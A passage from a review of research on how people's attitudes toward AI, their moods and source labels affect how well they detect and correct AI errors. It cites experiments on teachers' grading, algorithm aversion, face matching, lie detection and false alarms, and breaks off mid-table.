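The subgroup results hint at this. After harsh errors, the AI label widened the gap by 0.46 marks among teachers younger than 51, 0.44 among those with a postgraduate degree, 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly, and 0.53 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those who taught science and mathematics, and those less confident with technology.

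Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these contrasts because the confidence intervals overlap for some of them, including age. Rigissa Megalokonomou goes further in the university's announcement, saying that the people pushing AI into schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". But the experiment identified teachers who felt confident with technology, not those pushing for AI in schools. A teacher who feels confident with technology can still think that AI shouldn't grade children.

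### Can sceptics still be the better checkers?

The Greek result is compatible with the emissions-table experiment, in which people with a low opinion of AI missed fewer of its errors, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts when both were checking an AI, whereas Goulas and colleagues compared the effects of an AI label and a colleague label across teachers with all opinions of AI.

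Both findings can hold at once. In an invented example, sceptical teachers leave a gap of 1.5 marks under the AI label and 1.2 under the colleague label, while enthusiastic teachers leave 1.7 and 1.4. The AI label adds 0.3 marks to the gap in each group, but the sceptics still correct the AI better than the enthusiasts do. Scepticism could make a person stricter with AI than her colleagues are, without making her as strict with AI as she is with a human.

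### Did the AI label make the grader seem more competent?

Goulas and colleagues tried to find out why the label mattered. After entering a mark, teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through these impressions. For example, the label might change how able the grader seems, which might change how much of the error the teacher leaves in place. Multiplying the sizes of those two steps gives the size of the pathway.

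For harsh errors, the pathway through perceived ability accounted for 0.218 marks, or 73% of the label's effect, and the pathway through responsibility accounted for 0.143 marks, or 47%. These shares add up to 120%, so they overlap.

The ability pathway has a bigger problem. Goulas and colleagues interpret it to mean that the AI label made the grader seem more competent, so teachers left the low mark largely alone. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's, after both harsh and lenient errors. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the pathway could be positive only if teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error in place, which is the reverse of the proposed explanation. The researchers have deposited their data, so someone could check which account is right.

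The order of the questions is also a problem, because teachers decided on the mark before rating the grader's competence. A teacher who had just left a 5 in place may have rated the grader as able because she agreed with the mark. Goulas and colleagues had a good reason for this order, since asking about competence first might have influenced the marking. They call the mediation results suggestive, but in their conclusion they state more flatly that perceptions of competence and responsibility drive the difference between harsh and lenient errors.

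Teachers rated a harsh colleague lower than a lenient one, but they rated the AI about the same in both cases. Perhaps harshness seemed unkind or careless to them in a colleague but not in a machine. If so, the label effect might come from eagerness to correct a harsh colleague rather than from any special deference to AI. A third group that saw the 5 with no source attached would have helped separate these explanations.

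### Disliking AI and thinking it incompetent

Someone can object to AI grading and still believe that the AI counts correctly, which probably explains part of the mismatch between what the teachers said and what they did. Their answers were negative about letting AI grade and the ethics of it, but neutral about whether it could grade fairly. Many also left comments, and of those who voiced reservations, three in four raised moral concerns, mostly that AI can't take a student's circumstances into account. Only one in four raised technical limits. One teacher both complained that AI lacks emotional flexibility and called it "fair and accurate in science subjects".

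A teacher with that view has a reason to keep AI away from grading, but little reason to recount the answers when it has graded something. This can't fully explain the result, though, because a belief that AI marks without compassion should make teachers more likely to raise its harsh marks, and they raised them less.

Other research finds dislike that doesn't depend on performance. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people judged risk assessments attributed to algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than those attributed to humans, even when the two were equally accurate and equally biased. Joerling, Heuvinck and colleagues (2023), in *Technoism*, argue from twelve studies with 3,274 participants that some people are prejudiced against technology, to varying degrees. Such people dismiss objective evidence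 of how well it performs because they believe humans are superior in general.

Many people enjoy using a chatbot every day but know that it invents references. They may be more useful overseers than someone who finds AI distasteful but assumes it gets the facts right, because they expect errors and have some idea where to look.

Liking may also matter for only a short time. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both. Early on, those who liked one adviser better tended to rely on it more. Later, neither liking nor trust predicted whose advice they followed. If the same happens in review work, a questionnaire about feelings toward AI would predict an overseer's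 reliance on it better when she is new to the job than after months of reviewing.

### Attitudes people don't report

People's stated opinions may also differ from their automatic reactions. Psychologists try to measure these reactions with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants use two keys to sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when machines share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, researchers infer a favourable implicit attitude toward machines.

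Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, gave people this test and an ordinary questionnaire about their tendency to trust machines. The participants then screened X-ray images with an automated aid, whose errors varied in number and obviousness. Scores on the test and the questionnaire did not correlate significantly. When it was unclear how well the aid was performing, people with more favourable implicit attitudes trusted it more, even after accounting for their questionnaire answers. The researchers concluded that users may be unable to say accurately why they trust a system as much as they do.

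A conference poster by Koch (2017), *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, supports the same conclusion. Among 53 people, implicit and stated attitudes toward robots had a weak negative relationship, which in a sample that small may amount to no relationship. The same person can also score quite differently on an implicit test on two occasions, so some of the apparent independence between automatic reactions and stated opinions could be measurement error.

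Implicit attitudes are also related to how people use advice. In *You're not the boss of me, algorithm*, Morrison, Kelson and colleagues (2023) found that participants with more positive implicit attitudes toward algorithms stayed closer to an algorithm's forecasts, however much control they had over the final decision. This finding is about reliance and doesn't show who checks forecasts better.

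But implicit attitudes could explain the Greek teachers only if they were more favourable to AI than stated ones, and other studies suggest the opposite. Turel and Kalhan (2023), in *Prejudiced against the Machine?*, propose that people have an implicit prejudice against AI, as if it were a threatening "species", and try to override this prejudice. In their account, people are willing to take some algorithmic advice, but less willing the stronger their prejudice. The prejudice matters less as they learn how well the algorithm performs. In *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?*, an implicit test showed reservations about trusting a robot over a human, while the trust people stated on questionnaires followed how reliably the robot behaved.

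People with a hidden prejudice against machines can be expected to overrule them more than their stated opinions suggest. Some of the Greek teachers may have disapproved of AI openly but had a hidden favourable reaction to it. Nobody tested their implicit attitudes, so for now this is a weak explanation of why they deferred.

### Following the advice that one already agrees with

A reviewer who distrusts AI may still accept its output when it matches what she already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of a schoolteacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the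 teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran it shortly after a national scandal in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, so the civil servants may have been on their guard. The earlier effect may also have been weaker than it looked.

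Selective adherence was about equally strong for human and algorithmic advice in the Dutch work, so it can't explain why an AI label mattered to the Greek teachers. The Greek data also give no sign that strict teachers accepted harsh marks because they agreed with them, since the label's effect did not vary significantly with how leniently a teacher had marked an earlier exercise. Selective adherence could explain why distrust of AI offers so little protection in some cases, because a reviewer who shares the prejudice reflected in the AI's advice doesn't feel that they are deferring to a machine.

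Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, looked for the same thing in hiring. They asked 260 people, nearly all from Germany or Austria, to review scores supposedly produced by an algorithm for applicants to two jobs. Half saw fair scores, and the rest saw scores that put applicants with Turkish names about 10 points below equally qualified Germans on a 100-point scale. Participants could change any score.

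Those who saw biased scores changed them more, and on average the changes went against the bias. But when later asked whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, only 54 of the 130 people who had seen biased scores said yes, as did 15 of the 130 who had seen fair ones. If we treat these as a hit rate of 42% and a false-flag rate of 12%, the group had a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion of about +0.7. People could tell biased scores from fair ones to some extent, but they were reluctant to call an algorithm biased. People who changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias, so some may have corrected individual scores without noticing the overall pattern.

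The evidence for selective adherence in this study is weak. The researchers correlated three measures of attitudes toward Turkish people with the amount of editing in each of the two hiring rounds. Only one of the six correlations was significant, at −0.16, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. The amount of editing was also a crude measure, because it counted changes in either direction to all eight applicants.

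Participants with more negative feelings toward Turkish people were less likely to report a bias in favour of Germans. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis covered all 260 participants, and "no" was the right answer for the half who saw fair scores. People with warmer feelings toward Turkish immigrants may have been more likely to suspect discrimination whether or not it was there. The statistical model based on negative feelings classified 73.5% of participants correctly, the same percentage as if it had predicted that nobody would report a bias.

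In the hiring study, participants who saw biased scores and noticed the bias rated the fairness of algorithms in general at 39 out of 100, while those who missed it gave a rating of 51. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach expected noticing a bias to lower people's opinion of algorithms. If noticing had caused the whole 12-point difference, the average rating in the biased group should have been about 5 points lower than in the group with fair scores. It was only half a point lower (45.9 against 46.5). Much of the difference therefore probably existed beforehand, because people who already doubted that algorithms are fair were more likely to report the bias. This fits the finding that individual sceptics catch more errors, although here too the sceptics may just have been more willing to call an algorithm unfair.

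## What does hostility or fear toward AI cost?

People who distrust AI sometimes catch more of its mistakes, but rejecting too much also does damage. When an overseer discards a correct output, its replacement may be worse. Someone also has to look into every flag. The suspicious reviewer from the background section flagged 426 of 1,000 outputs to find 45 errors. If each flag takes five minutes to resolve, hers take about 36 hours, with nearly 32 spent on correct outputs. The lenient reviewer's flags take about 11 hours. When so many flags turn out to be false, the people who handle them may stop taking even the correct ones seriously.

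Rejecting an AI's predictions does little harm if the AI is poor. When Pearson and colleagues showed people predictions that were wrong half the time, participants who said they ignored them classified 70% of the faces correctly, compared with 62% for those who said they always used them. Rejection does more harm when the AI is better than the person, and most research on the subject uses such systems.

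### Losing faith in an algorithm after seeing it err

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read former business students' application data and predicted how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

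The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw how the model's predictions for 15 applicants had turned out, another made 15 predictions and saw how their own had turned out, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

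The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. This also happened in the three other studies that varied what people saw. In two of those, online participants guessed how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and 83% of them saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

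Participants seemed to forgive their own mistakes more easily than the model's. In the first study, the groups that had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in it above 3 on a five-point scale, on average, while the groups that had seen them rated it about 2.5. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues showed ordinary people an algorithm's errors, and many then chose not to use it. These results are often taken as evidence of hostility to machines, but the participants weren't selected for disliking algorithms. Their choice was also all or nothing, whereas an overseer can accept one output and reject the next. This matters because people object less when they keep some control. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were willing to use an imperfect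 algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pools 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and finds a modest average effect of 0.23. But people who use an algorithm more don't necessarily check it better, and an overseer who has lost her aversion may let more errors through.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally trust humans more than algorithms. But the control groups in the 2015 paper, who had seen no results, either preferred the model or had no clear preference.

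In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could then revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when they read that it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they read that it came from people. The pattern was similar for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction.

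Logg and colleagues also reran part of the airline passenger study without showing anyone how well the model performed. When participants had to stake their bonus on either the model or another participant, 88% chose the model. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. So some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is probably people's confidence in their own judgment.

The same may be true of experts. In another experiment, 70 national security professionals and 301 online workers made forecasts and then received advice. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from people, the two groups were about equally accurate, but when it came from an algorithm, the professionals were less accurate because they ignored it more. Their general reluctance to take advice explains this better than hostility to algorithms does. The evidence on accuracy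 covers only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

Two meta-analyses from 2025 combine the research of recent decades. In one of them, *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.21). This aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. But only 67 of the effects concerned behaviour, so this is mainly evidence about people's opinions and judgements.

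*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) covers 442 effects from 82,078 people and explains the mixed findings by what people think the task requires. People favour AI (d = 0.27) when they believe it is more capable than a human and that the case needs no personal treatment, and otherwise avoid it (d = −0.50). On this account, the same person might welcome AI for checking invoices but resent it for assessing patients. Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people responded most negatively to robots, but *AI aversion or appreciation* found that where people preferred AI, the preference was stronger for robots than for disembodied algorithms.

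Because the average is near zero, an organisation can't assume that its overseers will reject too much, though some people may still dislike AI.

### Overruling a system that is usually right

When a person and a machine give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so overruling the machine raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Suppose a face recognition system judges whether two faces match and is right 95% of the time, a person working alone is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 28% of the pairs, and she will be right in only about one in seven of those disagreements. If she overrules the system every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 95% to 75%.

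As Mueller and colleagues explain, she and the system can still do better together than either would alone if she corrects its errors and defers to it when she is wrong. In practice people find this difficult. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids*, ran five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with a simulated system's verdict on screen. The verdicts helped, but the people using them never did as well as the system did alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and failed to correct many of its mistakes, even when the system erred only on easy pairs, which people normally judge correctly more than 89% of the time.

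Hostility is a poor explanation for people both overruling correct verdicts and letting mistakes stand. If they were simply too ready to reject the system's verdicts, we would expect them to overrule more correct ones but let fewer mistakes stand. Doing badly at both suggests that they had trouble telling correct verdicts from mistakes.

The human's judgement may still contain useful information. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test in which researchers combined one face examiner's responses with the leading algorithm's. The combination was right every time, which neither achieved alone. An organisation could therefore improve its accuracy by combining an examiner's independent judgement with the algorithm's, even though giving her the last word could reduce it.

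### The AI lie detector

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied how people override AI verdicts in lie detection. Earlier research suggests that ordinary people do little better than chance at telling lies from true statements. The researchers showed 373 people ten written statements each, about things such as a car accident or an operation. Beside each statement was the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from a confident "deceptive" to a confident "truthful". The detector was right 89% of the time for roughly half of the participants and 54% of the time for the rest. The analysis excluded anyone who could not recall their detector's accuracy, so those included knew which kind they had. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale.

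The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. In this case it is the chance that a randomly chosen lie receives a more "deceptive" score than a randomly chosen true statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The better detector scored 0.90 on its own, but the participants who used it scored only 0.76. Those with the poor detector scored 0.57, not significantly different from its own 0.54. (News coverage such as Setionago's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (2026) presents these figures as percentages of correct answers, which they are not.)

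People resisted accusations of deception most. When the better detector called a statement deceptive, participants' answers were on average 17 points closer to "truthful" on a 100-point scale, compared with about 3 points closer to "deceptive" when it called a statement truthful.

The gap between the participants and the AI also grew as the AI became more confident. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident verdicts, but there may be a simpler explanation. Someone who always settles halfway between the AI's verdict and the middle of the scale will differ from the AI by 5 points when its verdict is 10 points from the middle and by 20 points when it is 40 points from the middle, even though she gives the AI the same weight both times. But if everyone did this, the statements would stay in the same order and the AUC would not fall, so the loss of accuracy must have another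 cause.

Overconfidence probably contributed. After the task, participants compared themselves with the AI on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better). Those with the 89% detector rated themselves slightly better than it, at 5.95 on average. Participants who rated themselves higher also departed further from the AI's verdicts, with a correlation of 0.34. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people also assume honesty by default and dislike accusing anyone of lying. The researchers didn't measure hostility to AI or include a comparison group with a human adviser, so participants might have resisted a person's accusations just as much.

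### Do these overrides come from hostility?

The same loss occurs outside the laboratory. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys recent economic experiments, including one on screening teachers in Ghana. In that experiment, full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading. But in an experiment on loans, people improved decisions by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the case. Overriding the AI seems to help when the person has information that the AI lacks.

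Several studies in the survey attribute rejection of AI to causes other than dislike. Managers failed to hand hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they overestimated their own skill, and they delegated more after feedback on their own errors. In another set of experiments, participants underused superior human agents as well as superior AI agents, apparently because they wanted to keep the decision for themselves. Irlenbusch also notes that resistance can be principled, for example when someone believes that a machine shouldn't make a certain kind of decision. Such a person may knowingly accept lower accuracy.

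The most direct evidence on attitudes is still the later face-matching experiment by Carragher and colleagues. People who doubted the system gained less from its help than people who trusted it, but the difference was under four percentage points. Distrust does reduce accuracy when a system is reliable, but much of the accuracy lost when people overrule machines would probably be lost even if everyone liked AI.

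### Marking work down because of its label

Dislike can also affect how people rate AI output, regardless of its quality. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) gave 145 medical students in Bonn a practice exam of 40 questions, half written by a lecturer and half by ChatGPT. The researchers labelled 20 questions as human-written and 20 as "ChatGPT-generated", but half the labels in each set were false. After each question, students rated its relevance and wording on seven-point scales.

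Students rated questions labeled as ChatGPT's lower for wording and slightly lower for relevance. The drop in wording ratings was about the same whether ChatGPT or the lecturer had written the questions. The differences were small, with average wording ratings ranging from 5.44 to 5.82. Students found the questions ChatGPT had really written slightly more relevant than the lecturer's, perhaps because they were easier. Students answered 77% of ChatGPT's questions correctly and 48% of the lecturer's.

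The lower ratings don't show that the students were better at detecting errors. They weren't looking for errors, and an expert had found ChatGPT's questions to be accurate. A student who rates every AI-labeled question slightly lower has not learned which ones are bad. A reviewer who did the same when deciding which outputs to accept would reject more of them without getting better at telling good ones from bad ones.

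It is also not certain that the label caused the lower ratings. Each question seems to have carried the same label for every student, so the 20 questions marked "ChatGPT" may have been a little worse. They also formed the second block of the exam, and if students worked through the blocks in order, some may have been tired or bored by then.

The students who disliked AI didn't show a significantly larger label effect either. In art auctions that Irlenbusch describes, however, attitudes did seem to matter. Buyers on average offered nearly the same for human and AI-made works, but people with positive views of technology paid extra for works they knew to be AI-made, while people hostile to AI preferred human work more strongly. Hostility may affect matters of taste more than answers to exam questions, because paying less for a picture that a machine made isn't an error in the way that rejecting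 a correct diagnosis is.

People may turn away from an AI before it has produced any output to judge. In a field experiment on a truck-sharing platform, also in Irlenbusch's survey, a voice chatbot got 11% fewer responses from drivers when it identified itself as AI at the start of a call. For a company that relies on its staff to answer an AI's questions or warnings, a drop in responses could be more serious than a slightly lower rating of the AI's output.

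### Crying wolf

Researchers who study alarms use the term "cry wolf effect" when false alarms make people respond more slowly to later warnings or stop responding altogether. An overseer may start to ignore an AI that raises too many alarms, and colleagues may do the same to an overseer who raises too many flags.

The second case could cancel everything a suspicious reviewer gains. Suppose her colleagues can't tell which flags are right without investigating them, and the share of her flags they investigate only equals the share that usually turn out to be right. The table applies this assumption to the three equally skilled reviewers from the background section.

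| Reviewer | Errors flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 23% | 7 |
| Neutral | 39 | 15% | 6 |
| Suspicious | 45 | 11% | 5 |

The suspicious reviewer flags the most errors, but her flags lead to the fewest corrections because her colleagues don't have the patience to investigate them all. If they did, her flags would lead to the most corrections.

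Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested how a single false alarm affects trust. They asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators or social media moderators and showed them 14 images that an AI had classified. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The rest saw no errors. Trust depended on when the false alarm came and how serious it was, not just on the AI's accuracy. The researchers warn that a company could inflate trust by arranging for a sequence to end well. Because participants saw at most one false alarm and rated their trust instead of deciding whether to respond to the next alarm, the study doesn't show how quickly people lose patience with repeated false alarms.

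There is also evidence that people keep relying on automated systems after those systems fail. Freel and colleagues cite work by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which people went on relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. In the emissions-table experiment, three wrong figures at the start made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Neither result directly tests how people respond to false alarms, because one involved a missed failure and the other involved wrong figures. Other research that Freel and colleagues discuss suggests that people's tolerance of false alarms depends heavily on how bad they think it would be to ignore a real one. A team that watches for brain haemorrhages may keep responding to an overly nervous reviewer's flags long after a team that checks invoices has stopped.

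### Fear of being replaced or blamed

Fear and dislike could affect an overseer differently. An overseer who dislikes AI has a reason to avoid its output. If she fears that it will take her job, she has a reason to make it look bad or to withhold corrections that would improve it. But she also has a reason to check it very carefully, since every real error she finds is an argument for keeping her.

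The experiments offer only hints about which of these happens. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model when it competed with a stranger's forecasts than when it competed with their own. They suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. But the comparison is between two separate studies, and nobody's job was at stake. Overconfidence in one's own judgment would produce the same pattern, and seems to have done so in the experiment by Logg and colleagues.

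An experiment by Greiner and colleagues, which Irlenbusch reviews, is more directly relevant to replacement. Participants on fixed pay used an algorithm's advice more when the researchers described it as "human-augmented". This suggests that people are more open to AI that supports their judgement than to AI that takes over from them. However, the experiment measured how much people used the advice, not how well they checked it, and someone who feels less threatened might also check less.

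*AI aversion or appreciation* also reports that, in situations where people prefer AI, the preference is stronger in countries with low unemployment. We would expect this if job fears made people resist AI, but countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways. Irlenbusch cites a study in which lower-class employees saw greater risks in asking a language model for help at work. This finding is self-reported and doesn't show whether those employees checked AI output differently, reported fewer of its errors or cooperated less with it.

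Fear of blame is more clearly connected to overseers' behaviour, though it can make them either more or less willing to accept an AI's decisions. In one study that Irlenbusch describes, experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. He thinks this may be a rational response from people who answer for a system they don't fully control. In another experiment, people who had delegated a task were treated more leniently when a machine had failed than when a human had. An overseer who expects such leniency could protect herself by letting the AI's decision stand.

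Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI*, studied attachment anxiety, which is insecurity in close relationships rather than fear of AI. They conclude that people with high attachment anxiety may overvalue AI advice and adopt wrong suggestions. Anxious overseers are therefore not necessarily sceptical of AI.

In the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues, people who worried more about AI itself tended to show better judgement, but the questionnaire combined fear with distaste and doubts about performance. To find out how fear affects checking, researchers would have to make some people afraid and leave others calm before the task begins.

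## Does changing how people feel about an AI change how well they check it?

In studies that compare people by their attitudes toward AI, those who doubt it may also be more careful in general or better at the task, and either would help them catch errors regardless of how they felt about AI. Asking about attitudes a week in advance, as Beck and colleagues did, doesn't rule out such differences. If people are randomly assigned to watch a cheerful or a gloomy film, the two groups should be about equally careful and skilled, so a difference in how they check the AI probably comes from the film.

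Experimenters can't randomly assign people a lasting dislike of AI, so they have to change something briefer, such as a mood, an emotion or the stance people take toward a system's advice. If changing someone's mood changes how they check an AI's work, we know that feelings can matter, but finding no effect wouldn't rule out an effect from years of enthusiasm or resentment.

### From a good mood to reliance

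Merritt (2011), in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, used film clips to put people in a good or bad mood before they screened X-ray images with a fictitious automated aid. At five points, Merritt measured their liking for the aid, their trust in it, their reliance on it, and how accurate they thought they and the aid were. Happiness increased liking and trust throughout the task. Of these attitudes and beliefs, only liking predicted reliance early on, while trust predicted it later. The aid's perceived accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

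This suggests that a good mood makes people like the aid, and that liking it makes them rely on it before they have had much chance to judge its work. The evidence for the second step is weaker. The experiment randomly assigned participants to see the cheerful clips but not to like the aid, so the link between liking and reliance is only a correlation, as it would be in a survey. Participants who liked the aid may have relied on it more for some other reason, for example because they found the X-rays difficult and were glad of the help.

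Reviewers who rely on an AI more, by accepting more of its outputs, can check it either worse or better. The reviewers in the background section checked 1,000 outputs with 50 errors among them. If a good mood turned the neutral reviewer into the lenient one, the number of outputs accepted would rise from 746 to 870 and the number of errors caught would fall from 39 to 30. But if something improved the weaker reviewer's d′ from 1.0 to 1.5, she would accept 746 outputs instead of 672 and catch 39 errors instead of 35.

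Merritt suggests that putting people in a good mood could make them like a new system, and that liking it may be key to relying on it appropriately. Encouraging people to like a system might help where staff reject a good one without considering it, but it could easily do harm when someone's job is to find the system's mistakes.

A dissertation that Merritt supervised at the University of Missouri–St. Louis did not find the same effect. In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, Shirase (2026) tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear in people who used an X-ray screening aid. Some of the inductions worked, but the emotions were not significantly related to trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general propensity to trust, a stable trait, strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

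The results may differ for several reasons. Merritt compared good moods with bad ones, whereas Shirase looked at specific emotions, some of which may differ little in their effect on trust. Shirase also split participants among five emotions, which left fewer people for each comparison and made a modest effect easier to miss. And Shirase's result concerns trust and reliance, while Merritt's early effect worked through liking. But Merritt also found that happiness raised trust throughout, and that finding did not replicate in a very similar task. The effect of mood on trust in an automated aid is therefore uncertain and probably not large.

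Research on trust between people gives some reason to study emotions separately. *Feeling and Believing* (Dunn and Schweitzer, 2005) reports five experiments in which happiness and gratitude made people more trusting in unrelated situations and anger made them less so. Anger, which people blame on someone else, had more influence than emotions they blame on circumstances, such as sadness. A study that combines anger and sadness as "negative mood" could therefore miss an effect that only one of them has.

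### Do happy people watch less closely?

*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023) comes closer to measuring oversight because it tested what people noticed. Forty-eight students spent 12 minutes writing about a happy memory, an infuriating one or the events of the previous day. They then sat in a simulator of a self-driving car that sometimes asks the driver to take over. A small robot beside them described events on the road. Each student drove once with a robot that was always right and once with one that got a third of its information wrong. Twice during each drive, the researchers paused the simulation and asked what the student could see, what was going on and what would happen next.

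Happy drivers scored 52% on these questions, compared with 72% for angry drivers and 71% for neutral ones. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the robots' instructions or in their scores on a standard questionnaire about trust in automation. If these results are right, a good mood can make people notice less without making them more trusting. An overseer in a good mood might then miss an AI's errors because she hadn't noticed the evidence of them, not because she trusted the AI more.

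The experiment is small, with 16 drivers in each group, and the happy group's ratings of their own happiness did not rise significantly after the writing task. The researchers suggest that these students' mood changed without their noticing. The group may also have happened to contain less observant people. Anger did rise clearly, but angry drivers noticed no more than neutral ones, so the experiment does not support the idea that a little hostility sharpens attention.

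The researchers had expected emotions to affect trust because the robots were new to the drivers. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* reports that Dunn and Schweitzer found no significant effect of emotions on trust when people already knew the person they were judging. If that carries over to machines, an overseer's mood should matter most in her first days with a system, as should her liking for it.

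People can also like a robot more without obeying it more. In *Happiness improves perceptions and game performance in an escape room* (2025), 46 students tried to get out of a room with a robot's help. The happy students found the robot more likeable, safer and more comfortable to be with than the angry students did. But the angry students followed its instructions more, and fewer of them escaped. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a better mood made people like the robot more and liking it made them rely on it more. Perhaps anger made students press on with whatever instruction they had, or perhaps students who were stuck needed more instructions.

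Fear could work differently, by making people less sure of their own judgment. Culley, Liechty and Madhavan (2013), in *The Effects of Affect and Inspection Duration on Decision Time and Confidence*, had 200 people look for weapons in simulated luggage images, which they could inspect for either two or six seconds. The researchers primed some of them for anger, fear or sadness. Those primed for fear were less confident in their decisions than the control group. The task involved no AI, but if it had, frightened screeners might have accepted the AI's verdict even where they had seen something wrong, so fear would not reliably make people more vigilant.

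### Mood and catching liars

Experiments in which people try to tell whether someone is lying provide more direct evidence on mood and error detection. The experimenters know who is lying, so they can count both the lies participants believe and the true statements they reject. These experiments are still only indirect evidence about AI, whose mistakes don't come with fidgeting or a nervous voice.

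Forgas and East (2008), in *On being happy and gullible*, showed people films to change their mood, then videos of speakers denying a theft. Half of the speakers were lying, and all had been offered free cinema tickets if viewers believed them. According to Forgas's later account in *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, only viewers in a negative mood detected deception better than chance. Happiness alone doesn't explain the poor detection, since viewers in a neutral mood also did no better than chance.

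A negative mood also made viewers more sceptical in general, and someone who calls more speakers liars will catch more liars even without better judgement. *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* (Reinhard and Schwarz, 2012) gives better evidence that a negative mood improves judgement. In two experiments, people in a negative mood judged both true and false messages more accurately than people in a positive mood. Greater scepticism alone would have made them less accurate on the true messages.

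Their third experiment suggests why. The researchers varied whether the speaker fidgeted or kept calm and, separately, whether the message was plausible. Sad participants judged only by the plausibility of the message, and happy participants only by the speaker's movements. What a person says is a better guide to whether they are lying than fidgeting, which many people take as a sign of lying. According to the theory behind the experiment, a sad mood signals a problem and makes people examine the details, while a happy mood signals that all is well and lets them rely on whatever stands out.

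Forgas describes an experiment that may be the closest parallel to checking AI output, which often reads smoothly whether or not it is correct. Participants judged 30 obscure claims, half of them true, printed in high or low contrast. People tend to believe claims that are easier to read. Participants in a positive mood showed this tendency, but a negative mood removed or even reversed it. In another experiment, students were asked misleading questions about an incident they had witnessed a week earlier. A signal detection analysis showed that a negative mood made them better at telling correct details from false ones.

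People who resent AI may not check it more carefully, because anger does not seem to have the same effect as sadness. Park and Daibo (2014), in *Effects of Anger and Sadness on Detecting Deception*, asked 47 students in Japan to write about something that had angered them, something that had saddened them or what they had done that morning. Each student then watched four interviews and decided who was lying.

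| Mood | Students | Correct judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 15 | 23 of 60 | 38% |
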